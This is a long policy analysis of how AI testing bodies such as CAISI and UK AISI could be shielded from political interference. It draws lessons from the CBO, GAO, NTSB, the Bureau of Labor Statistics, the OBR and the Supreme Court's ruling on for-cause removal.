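Being in the legislative branch protects a body less when the president can choose who runs it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, is also in the legislative branch. Its head serves a 15-year term, much longer than the CBO director's, but the president nominates that person, subject to Senate confirmation.

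In November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, to lead the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Heckman (2026) reports in *Trump taps OMB deputy to lead GAO amid rushed selection process* that the GAO has challenged the administration's spending and workforce decisions. Congress is supposed to send the president a list of candidates first, but FedScoop's *White House taps Eric Ueland, deputy to Russell Vought, as GAO nominee* found no sign that it had done so. If the Senate confirms Ueland, his term will last until about 2041. The long term is meant to protect the GAO from presidents, but in this case it would also protect Trump's choice from later presidents.

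### Credibility built by practice

CBO's first director, Alice Rivlin, took office in February 1975. She had worked in Democratic administrations and at the Brookings Institution, a think tank that many members of Congress considered left of centre, and Republicans doubted that she could be neutral. She later said that her most important contribution to CBO's credibility was insisting that it make no policy recommendations. CBO would set out options and their costs, and leave the choice to Congress. Members could therefore quote a CBO estimate without endorsing an opinion about the bill.

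The rule would not have convinced many people if CBO's numbers had always favoured one side. In its first year CBO questioned the budget assumptions of Gerald Ford, a Republican, which did not reassure his party. Then Rivlin announced that President Carter's energy plan would reduce oil imports by 20% less than he claimed. Carter was a Democrat and energy was his main domestic priority, so Republicans began to change their minds about CBO. CBO then clashed with President Reagan over his economic forecasts. CBO took about six years, under three presidents, to establish its reputation, which is longer than either UK AISI or CAISI has existed.

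Rivlin's successor, Rudy Penner, could have undone much of this but kept her staff and her rules. Joyce quotes a description of him as "a Republican Alice Rivlin". The third director, Robert Reischauer, had helped Rivlin set up the office.

Congress criticised Rivlin for holding press conferences and appearing on network television, and she cut back. Later directors have mostly kept out of the news, though their reports are public. The leaders of an AI testing body could do the same, publishing everything they safely can without becoming public critics of the government.

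CBO publishes computer code and data from its models, and its website links to 24 online collections of this material. It consults panels of outside economic and health advisers and reviews its work internally. CBO says it also has strict rules against financial conflicts of interest and limits its employees' political activities.

Openness takes staff time. Rivlin told the House Budget Committee that documenting a new model well enough for others to reproduce it competes with producing the next estimate. With 274 employees, CBO could spread this work across many people, but a testing body with a few dozen staff would have to give up some tests.

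### Checking its own forecasts

Each January CBO compares its projections with what happened. CBO (2026) reported that its June 2024 projections for fiscal 2025 had underestimated revenue by 6%, or $334 billion, and spending by 2%. The deficit was $214 billion smaller than CBO had projected, an error of 0.7% of GDP. CBO's average error on comparable deficit projections since 1985 is 1.1% of GDP.

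Tariffs explain much of CBO's deficit error. CBO has to assume that existing policies continue, so it projected $76 billion in customs duties. Trump began raising tariffs in February 2025, and the government collected $195 billion. Excluding customs duties, the deficit error falls to 0.3% of GDP. CBO also published this smaller figure, but its main tables count the tariff increase as a CBO error because earlier reviews treated similar surprises that way.

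Publishing its mistakes gives CBO's critics material. RealClearMarkets' *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026) called the annual review a useful reminder that CBO forecasts are "almost always wrong", and took its examples from CBO's own figures. In one example, CBO underestimated the previous year's deficit by $306 billion and then overestimated the next one, which weakens any charge of bias, though two years prove little. Critics can have this argument only because CBO publishes the numbers.

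CBO does not systematically check its estimates for individual bills, for two reasons Joyce gave in his 2021 testimony. Congress never enacts most of the bills, so nobody finds out what they would have cost. Many of the bills that do pass change existing programmes, and it is very hard to separate their effect on spending from everything else that affects it. CBO's record therefore depends heavily on its yearly projections of the whole budget, which anyone can compare with the actual results.

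### Clinton's health plan and the 1995 shutdown

In 1994 President Clinton's fellow Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress, and their leaders had appointed Reischauer. Clinton's most important proposal was a health plan under which people would buy insurance through new regional alliances. The administration said the plan would reduce the deficit over ten years.

According to Joyce's 2024 paper, CBO estimated that the plan would increase the deficit. It also decided that the alliances' transactions belonged in the federal budget, which helped opponents present the plan as a huge expansion of government. The plan never reached a final vote, but it had other serious problems, including opposition from insurers, so CBO's share of responsibility is uncertain. Still, Reischauer had published findings that damaged the main proposal of a president from the party that appointed him.

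Republicans won Congress that November, and when Reischauer's term ended they replaced him with June O'Neill. In 1995 they closed the Office of Technology Assessment but spent much of the year trying to make Clinton use CBO's economic forecasts instead of OMB's. CBO's forecasts were more pessimistic, so using them would have required the larger spending cuts that many Republicans wanted. Clinton had earlier promised to use CBO's numbers. The disagreement helped cause the government shutdown of 1995–96. Republicans treated the two offices differently mainly because they had an immediate use for CBO's work.

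### The 2017 amendments

In 2017 House Republicans tried to replace the Affordable Care Act, and CBO estimated that their plans would leave 23 million more Americans uninsured. *Republicans in House push for Congressional Budget Office cuts* (Becker, 2017) reported that Republicans and the White House had criticized the estimate. Republicans controlled both chambers and had appointed the director, Keith Hall, two years earlier.

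That July, Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, proposed abolishing CBO's Budget Analysis Division, which writes most of the cost estimates. His amendment would have eliminated 89 jobs, about a third of CBO's staff, and moved the division's duties to the director's office. Roll Call's *House to Vote on CBO Staff Cuts* (2017) explains that he used the Holman rule, a House rule that Republicans had revived for a one-year trial after decades of disuse. Scott Perry of Pennsylvania proposed cutting CBO's $48.5 million budget to $23 million.

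Another amendment would have closed the division and told CBO to collect estimates from four think tanks, according to a letter published by the R Street Institute (2017). The Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute are on the right, while Brookings and the Urban Institute are usually placed in the centre or on the left. Congress could then have chosen among four estimates instead of receiving one that it could hold somebody responsible for.

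Griffith argued that CBO was often wrong. According to The Washington Times (2017), his example was a sale of broadband spectrum that raised $40 billion after, he said, CBO had expected it to raise nothing. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, replied that losing the game did not entitle Republicans to "fire the ref". Eight former CBO directors had already written to congressional leaders defending the office.

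The House rejected Griffith's amendment by 309 votes to 116, with 120 Republicans joining 189 Democrats against it, according to UALR Public Radio. Slightly more than half of the Republicans who voted therefore opposed it. Perry's amendment failed by 314 votes to 107. Diane Black, the Republican chair of the House Budget Committee, opposed Griffith's amendment and promised hearings on improving CBO's models. Rivlin gave her 2018 testimony at the last of these hearings. By then the committee's chair was Steve Womack, a Republican who had also voted against Griffith's amendment.

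### The 2025 tax law

In 2025 Republicans extended tax cuts from 2017 that were about to expire. CBO's baseline follows current law, under which the cuts would have ended, so CBO counted the extension as a cost. It estimated that the new law would increase deficits by about $3.4 trillion over ten years. Trump claimed that Democrats controlled CBO and that its growth forecast was deliberately low.

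Senate Republicans got around CBO's estimate without interfering with the agency. They measured their bill against a "current policy" baseline, which assumes that expiring tax cuts continue. Suppose a tax cut worth $400 billion a year is about to end. Extending it for ten years costs $4 trillion against a current-law baseline and nothing against a current-policy baseline, although the government would borrow the same amount either way. CBO published estimates on both baselines. CBO says its estimates "are advisory only", and the Budget Committees decide how to enforce the budget rules.

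CBO therefore remained candid, but its finding lost much of its effect in the Senate. Swagel kept his job, and for fiscal 2026 the Republican Congress gave CBO $2.75 million more for cybersecurity than it had originally requested, after an intruder accessed some of its emails. The rest of its budget was flat, and Swagel expected to cut the staff from 274 to about 268 during the year. CBO's total funding was $74.75 million, about 50 percent more than in 2017 before adjusting for inflation.

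CBO has continued to contradict the White House. It estimated that Trump's fiscal 2027 budget would bring in $7.8 trillion less revenue than the administration projected. American Action Forum's *CBO's Estimate of the President's FY 2027 Budget* attributes the gap to different assumptions about growth, which the White House put at 3% a year.

### What an AI testing body lacks

Joyce's 2024 paper summarises the political scientist Philip Rocco's study of why CBO has survived. Persistent deficits gave it a lasting purpose. The Budget Committees protected it because its numbers made them more powerful. Other members found it more useful to get CBO to answer questions that suited them than to abolish it.

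CAISI and UK AISI have a lasting purpose too, since AI models keep becoming more capable. But neither has a client like the Budget Committees. The Commerce Department and the White House, which CAISI serves, can get advice elsewhere. Congress, which funds CAISI, has little regular use for its work. H.R. 9363 would give congressional committees one report a year, but they would have more reason to defend CAISI if they could ask it for technical assessments whenever they were writing an AI bill.

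Legislators would also need a reason to keep a testing body working when the other party was in power. A House majority that crippled CBO would lack its help after losing an election, when it would most want an independent check on the president. An opposition party currently gets almost nothing from a testing body that reports to ministers or a cabinet secretary, so it loses little if the government weakens that body. The unanimous committee vote for H.R. 9363 suggests that both American parties see some value in CAISI. Letting ranking members request assessments, as they can at CBO, would give the minority a more direct interest in protecting it. In Britain, opposition parties could get something similar through a select committee.

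The two testing bodies resemble CBO most in how often they produce results. But CAISI keeps many of its evaluations private, so outsiders cannot judge its full record. Most of CBO's estimates concern bills that few people have heard of, and they show committees how the office works before it has to estimate a controversial one. A testing body could build the same kind of record by publishing routine evaluations of models already on the market, where the findings are less sensitive and other researchers can repeat the tests.

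Warnings are harder to check. If testers find that a model can help someone make a nerve agent and the developer fixes the problem before release, nobody learns how much harm the model would have done. CBO has a similar problem with bills that Congress never passes, so it makes other predictions that it can check. Testers could do the same by predicting how next year's models will perform on a fixed set of tasks, then publishing the errors. This would take no new law, and testers would learn about their mistakes faster than CBO does because new models arrive so often.

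### Putting the testers in Congress

Moving CAISI into the legislative branch would stop a president from renaming it, redirecting it or dismissing its director. Congress could copy CBO's confidentiality rule, which requires the office to protect data as strictly as the department that supplied it does, and extend the rule to information from AI developers.

The move would create other problems. Testing for weapons risks relies on intelligence agencies and national laboratories, which belong to the executive branch and might share less with a congressional office. CBO's right to information, like the OBR's, does not cover companies, so the testers would still depend on voluntary agreements with them. A congressional body also could not become a regulator later, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give the job of executing laws to an officer it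 can remove. Britain would gain less from a similar move, because the government usually controls the House of Commons.

The executive branch would still want its own testers for decisions such as export controls. A smaller change would leave the tests at NIST and have a congressional office regularly review the methods and unpublished results. The GAO already audits federal programmes and would be the natural choice, but its next head may be a former White House budget official.

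## The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is closer to an AI testing body than the OBR and CBO are, because they mostly judge governments while it also judges private companies and their products. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines and in commercial spaceflight. For each one, it determines a "probable cause". It then recommends changes to whoever could prevent a repeat, but it cannot write rules, fine companies or ground aircraft.

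In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* gives the probable cause as Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its factory workers properly. It also attributes the accident to ineffective oversight of Boeing by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. The investigation took 17 months and produced 19 new recommendations.

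### Leaving the Transportation Department

Federal accident investigation began in the Commerce Department, now CAISI's parent, under a 1926 law. In 1938 Congress created an independent Air Safety Board. President Roosevelt abolished it two years later in a reorganisation and gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also regulated airlines.

In 1967 Congress gathered the government's transport agencies into a new Department of Transportation and placed the NTSB inside it. The board was independent by law, but it relied on the department for administration. The FAA, which the board often had to criticise, belonged to the same department.

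The board's influence soon proved limited. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA instead let the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, deal with the door through voluntary instructions to airlines. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

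Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act that December. In the act, it attributed the pressures on the board to the arrangement itself and accused no particular official. The board had to investigate industries that other agencies regulated, assess those agencies' rules, and reach conclusions that might embarrass them or their officials. Congress decided that no agency could do this unless it was "totally separate and independent" from the rest of the government.

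The bill that made the board independent also expanded regulation of hazardous cargo and authorized $35 million for rail safety, according to the Office of Management and Budget's memo to President Ford, *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15223* (1974). Ford signed the bill in January 1975. Independence would not have prevented the Paris crash, because the board gained no power to force the FAA to act.

### Members

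The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), no more than three may come from one party, and at least three must be chosen for their technical standing and knowledge of transport safety. One member serves as chair for three years and needs a separate confirmation for that job.

The terms are staggered, so a new president cannot immediately fill every seat for a full term. A member whose term has expired can also stay until a successor arrives. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) shows that two of the four sitting members were serving on expired terms in April 2026, one of which had ended in December 2023. Letting members stay prevents the kind of leadership gap that CAISI has, but members on expired terms have less security, because the president can replace them as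 soon as the Senate confirms somebody else.

The party limit gives the opposition's supporters a vote and access to the evidence. It does not protect individual members. President Trump has dismissed one from each party since May 2025, the second over misconduct allegations that the member denies, according to CBS News' *NTSB member who responded to D.C. midair crash fired by White House*. Retirements also shrink the board. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, reported in August that the vice chairman's departure would leave three members unless another took office before 2 October.

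### The direct budget request

Most federal agencies send their spending requests to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which can cut them before the president sends Congress a budget. Agencies normally may not volunteer their original figure.

When the NTSB sends a budget request to the president or OMB, it must send Congress a copy at the same time. The 2019 edition of the U.S. Code also forbids any other part of the government to require the board to submit its budget requests, testimony or comments on legislation for review before Congress gets them. If the board asked for $160 million and OMB allowed $145 million, for example, the members of Congress who write the spending bills would see both figures and could ask OMB to explain the difference, though they could still provide less than either.

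Recent letters to Congress suggest that this protection depends on how the board uses it. For fiscal 2025 the NTSB presented "the NTSB's request" of $150 million. For fiscal 2026 it presented "the president's request" of $145 million, $3 million less than Congress had authorized. The chair, Jennifer Homendy, sent the 2027 letter "in compliance with" OMB guidance, and it again gives the president's figure and thanks him for his support. The board may have shown Congress its own figure separately, but the last two letters don't show whether it wanted more money.

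CAISI's budget requests must pass through NIST, the Commerce Department and OMB. Even with the annual report that H.R. 9363 requires, Congress would not see what the director originally requested. A short clause modelled on the NTSB's rule would fix this.

The NTSB received $145 million in fiscal 2025 and had 416 employees that September, down from 445 the year before. According to Ewing, Homendy told Congress during the 2025 federal downsizing that the agency had kept its staff, but a hiring freeze prevented it from replacing everyone who left. Independence has not brought much growth either. The NTSB (2023) said that its workforce had stayed at about 400 since 1997.

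An agency without a host also has to pay for its own building. The NTSB's rent is about $11 million a year, more than CAISI's entire budget. For fiscal 2027, the agency asked for a further $42 million to move its headquarters and warned that without the money it would have to significantly cut its safety staff.

### Evidence, publication and lawsuits

The NTSB can subpoena companies as well as government departments, which neither the OBR nor the CBO can do. It also takes the lead when other federal agencies investigate the same accident.

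Investigators place their factual reports in a public docket. In 2025 the board itself adopted 18 of its major reports, and staff issued another 1,418 under delegated authority. The law also requires the board to report to Congress every July (U.S. Code, 2011). The latest report lists the recommendations that transport agencies refused and the required investigations that the board did not complete or that were running late. An AI testing body with a similar duty would have to list the models it was expected to test but did not.

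Federal law bars lawyers from using the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Victims can still use the investigators' factual reports, but they cannot present the board's opinion about the cause to a jury. Companies therefore have less reason to contest the board's findings, and the board can write them without worrying that they will decide a large lawsuit.

This protection leaves regulators free to act on what the board finds, whereas H.R. 9363 bars the use of developers' information for regulation. The NTSB's rule seems the better model for dangerous AI capabilities.

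### How often people follow the recommendations

The board grades each response to its recommendations as acceptable or unacceptable. The transportation secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, but companies don't have to. The board once asked the FAA to bring all commercial air tours under a single set of safety standards. The FAA argued that its existing approach and a newer rule on safety management were enough, and said it would do no more. In 2025 the board voted to close the recommendation as "unacceptable action".

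The NTSB has issued more than 15,700 recommendations since 1967 and closed over 13,000 of them. Recipients carried out the recommended action in 82% of the closed cases. That rate stayed between 80.5% and 82.5% every year from 1988 to 2008, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009).

However, the 82% figure leaves out open recommendations, including many that agencies are resisting. The annual report gives these numbers for the Transportation Department's agencies and the Coast Guard:

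| Recipient | Closed as acceptable in 2025 | Closed as unacceptable in 2025 | Still open with an unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation regulator (FAA) | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Road vehicle safety regulator | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Rail regulator | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| All, including smaller recipients | 36 | 7 | 197 |

The last column is a backlog from many years, so it cannot be combined with the 2025 closures into a single rate. Outside counts are less favourable than the board's. The Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of recommendations to the FAA over 25 years had ended as unacceptable or been superseded after a later crash. Another journalism centre found that the rail regulator had acted on five of 81 recommendations (*Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations*, 2026).

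Public attention can speed up action on the board's recommendations. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Five weeks later the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the helicopter route, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. The board had also long urged the FAA to require equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. According to FlightGlobal's *Firing of NTSB member Todd Inman comes amid battle in Washington*, the FAA used to call this unnecessary but now supports it.

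The board has also spoken openly about safety problems since the collision. WBHM's *NTSB warns that defense bill could undermine aviation safety changes* reports that the NTSB publicly warned that a defence bill could weaken safety around Washington, although leaders of both parties on the armed services committees defended the wording. In July 2026, six months after its final report and 50 recommendations, the NTSB (2026) complained that many of the serious safety gaps were no closer to a solution.

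### The party system

With about 400 staff, the NTSB cannot employ a specialist in every engine and control system, so it invites organisations that know the equipment to join an investigation as "parties". In an airline crash, the parties usually include the manufacturer, the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA.

Party experts work in groups on subjects such as engines or air traffic control. An NTSB specialist leads each group and produces a factual report. The parties can propose findings, but they do not take part when NTSB staff analyse the evidence or when the board votes on the cause. They have to keep their lawyers and insurers out of the investigation, and under the party agreement only the NTSB may release information about it.

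Critics say this gives companies influence over findings that could cost them a lot of money. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* describes concern about the board's heavy reliance on experts with a stake in the result, even for gathering facts and analysing data. Some specialists want the board to use government laboratories and universities more. But experts there would know less about how a particular factory works, and some of them also depend on industry money.

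The board can punish a party that breaks the rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash involving the company's driver-assistance system for releasing information without permission. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information in the door-panel case after a Boeing executive discussed the case with reporters. Both investigations continued because the NTSB already had physical evidence and could issue subpoenas. If CAISI excluded a developer for similar behaviour, it would probably lose access to the model it was testing.

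Parties in a crash investigation also check one another's claims. A manufacturer might prefer to blame the pilots, and the pilots' union will look for a fault in the aircraft. In a private AI test, the developer is often the only company involved, so no other participant has both the knowledge and a reason to challenge its account.

### Accidents and private tests

Airliner crashes are public, the law requires the NTSB to investigate them, and survivors and relatives want answers. The board helped 3,891 survivors and relatives in 2025. AI tests before release happen in private with the developer's consent, and if a test prevents a disaster, there are no victims to demand that Congress act.

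Some of the NTSB's safeguards do not depend on a public accident, so they would also work for AI testing bodies. These include a direct budget request, a ban on outside review of testimony, and a board with members from both parties, though the board would need to delegate routine tests to staff, as the NTSB does with most of its reports. The duty to reply within 90 days would also apply, but with a much shorter deadline for an unreleased model.

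The board's other powers fit an investigator of AI incidents better than a body that tests models before release. If an AI agent broke into a company's network, an investigator could subpoena the logs, the agent's instructions and the version of the model involved. A similar power before release would amount to compulsory testing. Limits on using findings in lawsuits would also matter more after an incident, when victims might sue. The party system would work better too, since the victim and the company that deployed the agent could check the developer's explanation.

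Such an investigator should probably be separate from the testing body. If CAISI or UK AISI had tested the model before release and missed the fault, it would be judging its own work. The NTSB could criticise the FAA's oversight of Boeing because the two agencies are separate. Separation would also mean that testers would not have to subpoena companies whose voluntary cooperation they need. The House's draft Great American AI Act would combine the two roles in one centre, which could make developers reluctant to report much.

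Congress would have to define which incidents trigger an investigation. In aviation, the trigger is mostly a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. An AI law might use unauthorised access to an outside system, or financial losses above a set amount. If the definition were vague, officials could avoid investigating an embarrassing case by deciding it did not qualify.

International aviation rules also cover crashes of foreign-built aircraft. The country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation, and the country that built the aircraft can send a representative with technical advisers. When a Boeing 787 crashed at Ahmedabad in June 2025, India led the investigation and the NTSB took part. Governments have no equivalent agreement for AI, so British investigators looking into an incident caused by an American model would have to rely on the developer's cooperation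 or a request to the US government.

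## Fixed terms and protection from dismissal

NTSB members serve five-year terms, and the law allows the president to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump has dismissed two of them anyway. Since June 2026, when the Supreme Court gave presidents much more freedom to dismiss the heads of federal agencies, clauses like this one have offered much less protection in the United States, though they still work in Britain.

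### Four kinds of protection

A term of office sets how long a leader may serve. For-cause protection limits the reasons for dismissing the leader before then. A staggered board divides control among several members whose terms end in different years. Legislative consent requires a committee or chamber to agree to a dismissal. The OBR has all four. Its three senior members serve staggered terms, and the chancellor can dismiss them only for listed reasons and with a committee's consent. CBO's director has only a term, which either chamber of Congress can cut short.

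A fixed term does little by itself to protect a director from dismissal. Suppose a commerce secretary appoints one director on 1 January 2027 for five years and another with no set term, and in June each of them reports something embarrassing. If the law contains no other protection, the secretary can dismiss both immediately. The term makes a difference only at the end of 2031, when the first director has to leave or ask for reappointment. A director who wants to stay has a reason to please the secretary as that date approaches, so a renewable term could make a leader less candid.

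According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), James Madison proposed in 1789 that the comptroller of the Treasury serve for a set number of years "unless sooner removed by the President". The comptroller would have depended on the president to keep his job and on the Senate to be reappointed.

Staggered terms also need for-cause protection. On a five-member board where one term ends each year, a new president can replace one member a year and cannot appoint a majority until the third year. If the president can dismiss members at will, he or she can remove all five on the first day.

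### CAISI's leaders in 2026

Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, started as CAISI's director on Monday 20 April and was out by Thursday. The Commerce Department said it had picked Burns but chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

Unnamed sources gave The Washington Post a different account, relayed in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). They said the White House had pushed Burns out because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had fought bitterly with the administration. Transformer also attributed the removal partly to hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's quick exit is well documented, but the account of the motive comes from anonymous sources.

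If the post had legal protection, the disagreement over whether Burns had taken up the job would matter. A for-cause rule normally applies only once somebody holds an office, so a department could avoid it by withdrawing the appointment before the paperwork was finished.

Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over in late April. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he was resigning but, according to the Financial Express, gave no reason. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a department official who said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. If so, no one has been appointed to lead CAISI permanently since Burns left. There is no public evidence that anyone forced Fall out.

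Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, also became acting director. Officials said in July that they expected to name a permanent director within weeks. ABC News reported on 8 November that there was still no permanent director, and the post appears to be vacant as of December.

For-cause protection might have kept Burns in office, but it could not have stopped Fall from resigning or ensured that someone replaced him. An administration that wants a weak testing body can leave the director's job empty without a pretext. Congress could set a deadline for filling every vacancy, or name a career deputy who takes over automatically.

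H.R. 9363 gives the director no fixed term and sets no rules on dismissal. The courts have long held that the power to appoint an official includes the power to remove that official unless a statute provides otherwise, so the commerce secretary could dismiss the director at any time.

### A four-year term at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the Labor Department, publishes the monthly US employment figures. On 1 August 2025 it reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged.

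The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer by 86 votes to 8 in January 2024, and she had more than two years of a four-year term left. The term didn't protect her, because by law the commissioner serves four years "unless sooner removed", and the president doesn't have to give any particular reason for the removal. Her case is about the closest parallel to an AI testing body among existing agencies. A technical unit inside a cabinet department published a finding that the president disliked, and its head lost her job within hours.

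The next monthly report after the dismissal was still weak, showing only 22,000 new jobs in August and revising June to a loss of 13,000. Career staff compile the numbers by published methods and release them on a calendar set well in advance, and the commissioner normally sees them only once they are almost final. Trump's first choice as a replacement, E. J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, had harshly criticized the bureau. The White House withdrew his nomination that September after he failed to win enough support in the Senate.

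When McEntarfer was dismissed, the bureau's routines and the Senate's power to refuse a nominee protected the Bureau of Labor Statistics more than her fixed term did. CAISI has no release calendar, its director needs no Senate approval, and a new director could change which models it tests. Dismissing a CAISI director over an unwelcome result would therefore probably do more damage than dismissing McEntarfer did.

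### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

The US constitution sets out how presidents appoint senior officials but doesn't mention dismissing them. President Wilson fired a postmaster without the Senate's consent, which the law required, and in *Myers v. United States* (1926) the Supreme Court struck down that law. Congress therefore cannot give a Senate committee a veto over dismissals like the one the Commons Treasury Committee holds at the OBR.

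Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the court allowed a weaker restriction. William Humphrey was a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. President Roosevelt dismissed him two years into a seven-year term without giving any of the reasons the law required. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. All nine justices sided with the executor. They reasoned that the commission mostly assisted Congress and the courts, so it did not use the president's executive power.

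For 90 years Congress relied on the ruling as it created dozens of agencies whose leaders could be dismissed only for cause. Trump began dismissing those leaders in 2025. In March he fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In May he removed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's Democratic vice-chairman. Brown's term had more than a year to run, and the White House did not publicly accuse him of any of the three offences in the law. Members of at least eight agencies sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

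A district judge ordered the government to reinstate Slaughter, but the Supreme Court suspended the order while it considered the case. It heard arguments in December 2025 and ruled on 29 June 2026, 15 months after her dismissal. Even if she had won, she would have missed more than a year of the commission's work, long enough for a testing body's director to miss the testing of several generations of models.

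She lost by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises it for him. The FTC exercises that power by writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies in its own proceedings, and suing in federal court. The court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

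Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the ruling would weaken other safeguards too. A president can get around a requirement for members from both parties by firing everyone from the other party, and can end a long term whenever it becomes inconvenient. Enough dismissals could leave a commission with only its chair.

In its decision, the court declined to define the full extent of executive power and left aside the judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court. It also suggested that the Federal Reserve, the central bank, might be an exception because of its historical roots in the first national banks. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court kept in place an order protecting Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) explains that the administration had not let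 her argue her case first. The justices voted five to four and did not finally decide whether Trump could remove her. A new AI testing body has no history like the Federal Reserve's to support a similar exception.

### What Congress can still do

Congress might be able to protect a testing body that exercises no executive power. In *Slaughter* the majority contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which an older case had treated as help for Congress. A body that tested only models that developers volunteered, and reported on them, could claim that its work is informative. CAISI would struggle to claim this because it sits in a cabinet department and helps the president's advisers. Roberts wrote that Congress could create independent agencies to assist with its own work but could not "foist" them on the president.

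Lower courts could reasonably disagree about how *Slaughter* applies to the NTSB, Brown's old agency. The NTSB is not a regulator, so it looks much less executive than the FTC, but it can subpoena companies and it hears appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended.

Compulsory testing would make it harder to protect a testing body's director from dismissal. The majority held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. If Congress let CAISI order developers to hand over unreleased models, its director would look more like an FTC commissioner. The draft Great American AI Act raises the same problem because it would have CAISI license auditors. Congress could try letting the commerce secretary demand models while a protected director runs the tests, but no court has ruled on that arrangement.

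Protection from dismissal is more promising if a department head appoints the director. Under H.R. 9363 the commerce secretary would make the appointment, which probably makes the director an "inferior officer", an official who answers to a superior below the president. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has twice upheld limits on dismissing certain inferior officers appointed by department heads. *Slaughter* did not explicitly address these officials, though its reasoning casts some doubt on the older cases.

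Congress could therefore add a sentence to H.R. 9363 allowing the secretary to dismiss the director only for neglect of duty, misconduct or inability to do the job. A president who wanted the director gone would have to get the secretary to find a lawful reason, or replace the secretary. This is a modest obstacle, but it could have made Burns harder to remove. The protection might fail in court, especially if the president claimed a right to dismiss the director personally. Adding it would pose little legal risk to the rest of the bill, because in earlier cases the court struck out only the invalid clause.

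Requiring Senate confirmation is legally safer. Senators could refuse an obviously unsuitable nominee, as the bureau's case suggests. Requiring confirmation would also bring the post under the Vacancies Act, which generally limits acting service to 210 days unless the president nominates somebody. Raman's time would then run out in mid-February 2027. But confirmation can take months, and senators could use the hearings to fight over AI policy in general.

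The Congressional Research Service also suggests requiring a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part in a decision, or a vote of more than a simple majority. These rules suit agencies that people fear will act too aggressively, but opponents of a testing body would usually be content for it to do nothing. If a five-member board needed three members to approve a report, a president could stop its reports by dismissing three.

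Congress could instead require the government to explain dismissals in advance. The law on inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies, requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 of them without doing either. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. A notice rule deters only presidents who want to avoid public criticism.

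### Committee consent in the United Kingdom

British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament for limiting ministers' power to dismiss officials. Parliament can therefore use all four kinds of protection, as it did for the OBR.

| Protection | Executive-branch body in the United States | Public body in the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Term of office | Allowed, but the president can usually end it early | Allowed |
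| For-cause protection | Invalid for agency heads like the FTC's; unsettled for officials whom a department head appoints | Allowed |
| Staggered board | Allowed, but weak if the president can dismiss members at will | Allowed |
| Legislative consent to dismissal | Not allowed | Allowed |

On his first day as UK chancellor in September 2022, Kwasi Kwarteng removed Tom Scholar, the Treasury's most senior civil servant. He could not have removed the chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility without the agreement of Parliament's Treasury Committee, a protection Scholar did not have.

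UK AISI's directors are much closer to Scholar's position. Civil service rules give them some protection as employees, but no act sets their term, restricts their removal or gives a committee a say. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ served as the institute's interim director from September 2025. Interim leaders are especially exposed because a minister can replace them by appointing a permanent director.

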